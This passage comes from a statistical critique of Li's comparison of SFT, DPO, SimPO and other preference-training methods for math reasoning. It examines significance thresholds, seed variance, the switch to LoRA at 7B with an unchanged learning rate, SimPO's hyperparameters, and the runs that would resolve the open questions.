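| Lead at 7B | Strict lead | Passes if σ is below | Flexible lead | Passes if σ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 7.43 | 3.2 | 4.70 | 2.0 |
| IPO over SFT | 4.93 | 2.1 | 2.80 | 1.2 |
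| KTO over SFT | 3.79 | 1.6 | 2.20 | 0.9 |
| SimPO over SFT | 9.40 | 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.3 |
| SimPO over DPO | 1.97 | 0.8 | −4.02 | no lead |

These limits don't include question noise, which is about 1.1 points here by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons. Including it lowers the limits for DPO over SFT only slightly, to 3.1 and 1.9. Because nobody named this pair in advance, a stricter analysis would correct for all ten pairs, which lowers the limits to 2.0 and 1.3.

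The standard deviations elsewhere in the paper fall both above and below these limits. At 1.5B, the corrected runs of SFT and DPO had standard deviations of about 0.7, and spreads that small would make the crossover very secure under either rule. In the separate study of DPO variants, however, DPO's standard deviation over five seeds was 2.27 points. If DPO's spread at 7B were that large and SFT's were 0.72, DPO's lead would be 3.1 standard errors under strict matching and 2.0 under flexible matching. Only the lead under strict matching would still be significant after correction for ten pairs.

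The origin of the 2.27 figure is unclear, though. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods in that study ended with identical training losses for all five seeds, yet every method's accuracy varied. The models always gave their most likely answer, so identical models should have had identical scores.

At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li gives their standard deviation as 2.01 points and suggests that training may become less stable as models grow. The sample standard deviation is 2.84 points, but with only two runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 1.3 to 91 points, which is too wide to support a trend. If we used 2.84 as DPO's standard deviation at 7B, DPO's lead over SFT at that size would be 2.5 standard errors under strict matching and 1.6 under flexible matching.

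The crossover between SFT and DPO is therefore probably real for Li's recipes as they were run, though the evidence is weaker under flexible matching. SimPO's first place at 7B is undetermined. It holds only under strict matching and if σ is below 0.8, or below 0.5 if we include question noise.

Li also reports a reversal between two benchmarks at 1.5B, where SimPO ranks last on GSM8K but second on MATH. But only 0.54 points separate the best and worst of the five methods on MATH. With 5,000 problems and scores near 27%, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order on MATH is little better than random.

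### Low-rank fine-tuning only at 7B

Li used full fine-tuning for the main comparison up to 3B and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) at 7B, the default for that size in Li's software, oxRL. To separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size, Li also trained SFT, DPO and SimPO with LoRA at 3B.

| Strict score | 3B, full | 3B, LoRA | 7B, full | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 | not run | 76.42 |
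| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 | not run | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | not run | 85.82 |

Li's abstract says this design confirms that model size, not LoRA, drives the reversal. However, the main text says the experiments can't fully separate the two causes because full fine-tuning at 7B was infeasible on the available hardware. Li still considers LoRA an unlikely explanation because it made no detectable difference at 3B.

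The best evidence for Li's view is the comparison between the two LoRA columns, which holds the technique constant. SFT leads DPO by 2.0 points at 3B and trails by 7.4 at 7B. But SFT's lead at 3B comes from one run of each method and passes the one-sided test only if σ is below 0.9 points. Li instead emphasizes that DPO gained 67.9 points between the two sizes and SFT gained 58.4. Most of that gain is unrelated to the methods, because the untrained model's score rose 65.1 points.

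The 3B scores are also a poor basis for ruling out an effect of LoRA. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching, so strict matching mostly measured its formatting. *Algorithm Baselines*, a results page for the training library verl, lists 86.1% for the same model after LoRA training with GRPO. Li reports using no worked examples in the tests at 0.5B and eight at 1.5B and 7B, but does not give the number at 3B.

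Training with SFT narrowed the difference between the strict and flexible scores at 3B from 52 points to 26, which Li describes as a partial repair of the formatting problem. But most of the narrowing came from the flexible score, which fell by 19 points to 44.3%, while the strict score rose by only 7. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further, to 42.9% and 40.6%. By the flexible score, all three methods made the 3B model much worse, so the experiment is weak evidence about which one would help most at 7B.

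Two of the three LoRA scores at 3B, SimPO's 6.90% and SFT's 18.04%, exactly match the original full fine-tuning scores from before the seed fix. If the scores of two such runs typically differed by about 1 point, or 13 questions, the chance of at least two exact ties in three comparisons would be about 0.3%. The ties could still be a coincidence, but they are a reason to check that each score comes from the right model.

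An exact match is especially surprising because Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both techniques, although LoRA typically needs a much higher one. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated that LoRA needs a rate 9.8 times as high. Preliminary evidence suggested a factor of about 15 for runs of fewer than about 100 steps. The company's user guide, *lora primer*, describes keeping the old rate after switching to LoRA as a common mistake.

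Li's 7B models may therefore have trained at roughly a tenth of a suitable learning rate. SFT gained only 0.6 points, as one would expect if the model hardly changed. But DPO and SimPO gained 8 and 10 points at the same rate, so undertraining could explain the reversal only if it affected SFT much more than the other two.

The training times suggest that the 7B models may also have received more updates than the smaller ones. SFT took 14 minutes at 1.5B, 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B, all on a single GPU. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning for each pass. With the same number of updates, a 7B run using LoRA should have taken around 20 minutes. However, memory-saving techniques can slow training considerably, and Li lists the same number of epochs (passes through the data) for every size. If the 7B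 models did receive many more updates, the comparison would mix the effects of model size and training length.

### SimPO's settings

SimPO's last place at 1.5B may be due more to its settings than to its design. Li says the variant study used each method's published defaults, but lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues, who proposed the method, used 2.0 or 2.5 and found that 10 worked better in some cases. They also tried four learning rates for each preference method, whereas Li used one rate throughout.

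The other main setting in SimPO is the target margin γ. Dividing γ by β gives the amount by which the preferred answer's average log probability per token should exceed the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues' settings give targets between 0.12 and 0.8, while Li's γ of 0.5 and β of 0.1 give a target of 5. Li's target means that a typical token in the preferred answer should be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer, compared with at most 2.2 times for Meng and colleagues' targets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues from an analysis of SimPO's gradients that the outcome is highly sensitive to β.

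Li used the same β and γ at 7B, where SimPO did well, so unsuitable settings don't explain the whole change. But the conclusion applies only to a fixed recipe. With tuning, SimPO might not have ranked last at 1.5B, and then it could not have risen from worst to best.

Meng and colleagues' own GSM8K results at 7B and 8B are quite different from Li's. In all four of their setups, the SFT model that preference training started from scored 5 to 18 points higher than the SimPO model. SimPO beat DPO in two setups and lost to it in the other two. These models were trained on general conversations, not mathematics problems, so the results don't contradict Li's, but they do show that having 7B parameters isn't enough for SimPO to rank first on GSM8K.

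### Did none of the variants beat DPO?

Li's second main finding is that none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed DPO at 1.5B. The 20 include DPO itself, so there were 19 comparisons. Each method was run with five seeds, and correcting for the 19 comparisons lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

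Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point. That would require much less noise than the study had. With DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, the earlier formula gives

D = 2.8 × 2.27 × √(2/5) = 4.0 points

before correction for multiple tests, and about 5.5 points after it. Estimating the standard deviation from only five runs raises both figures further. The chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point was only about 10% even without the correction, and detecting it with 80% power would take 81 seeds per method.

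The two best variants, ORPO and DPOP, averaged 4.1 points (p = 0.013) and 3.9 points (p = 0.019) more than DPO. Neither result passes the corrected threshold, but the uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. It is accurate to say that no variant was shown to beat DPO, but the results don't establish that none does, and they don't support Li's advice that developers can safely ignore the alternatives.

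A single test of all the methods together has more power than 19 separate ones. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two worst, the averages of the other 18 methods have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, whereas noise alone would produce about 1.1. An analysis of variance, which compares these two spreads, rejects the hypothesis that the 18 methods are equal (F = 5.1, p < 0.001). The choice of loss function therefore seems to change the average by a few points, somewhat more than the 1 point Li attributes to it. Part of that difference could come from untuned settings, and the test assumes that the reported spreads reflect training seeds.

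### The runs that would settle the matter

Two checks require no new training. Li says the raw outputs are public, so anyone can rescore the 7B answers with the combined matching rule. The training logs, if they still exist, would show whether the 7B models received the same number of updates as the smaller ones.

The following 17 runs would answer most of the remaining questions, all with the corrected seed code:

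- Full fine-tuning at 7B for SFT and DPO, with five seeds each, and the learning rate and number of updates used at 1.5B. If DPO's true lead is 4.7 points and σ is 2.3, five seeds have about a 90% chance of detecting it.
- LoRA at 7B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with one run each of SFT and DPO. A large gain for SFT would suggest that the original rate was too low.
- SimPO at 1.5B with a β of 2 and a γ of 1, with five seeds. A large rise from 38.7% would show that its original settings were at fault.

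The first group needs more than one GPU per run, because the weights, gradients and optimizer values of a 7B model take up more than 100 gigabytes during ordinary full fine-tuning. Li lists eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and Meng and colleagues trained 7B and 8B models on eight of the same type. Even if each run is as long as Li's slowest timings imply, all 17 would take about 100 GPU-hours, less than half the original study's total, and cost about $300 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour.

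Determining whether SimPO or DPO is better at 7B would be harder. If SimPO's true lead is 2 points and σ is 2.3, it would take about 17 seeds per method, or nearly 200 GPU-hours with LoRA. It makes sense to rescore the existing answers first, since the lead may disappear. The comparison between SFT and DPO is more urgent. If DPO also wins with full fine-tuning at 7B, LoRA did not cause the crossover. If SFT wins clearly, the most likely explanation is the switch to LoRA at an unchanged learning rate.
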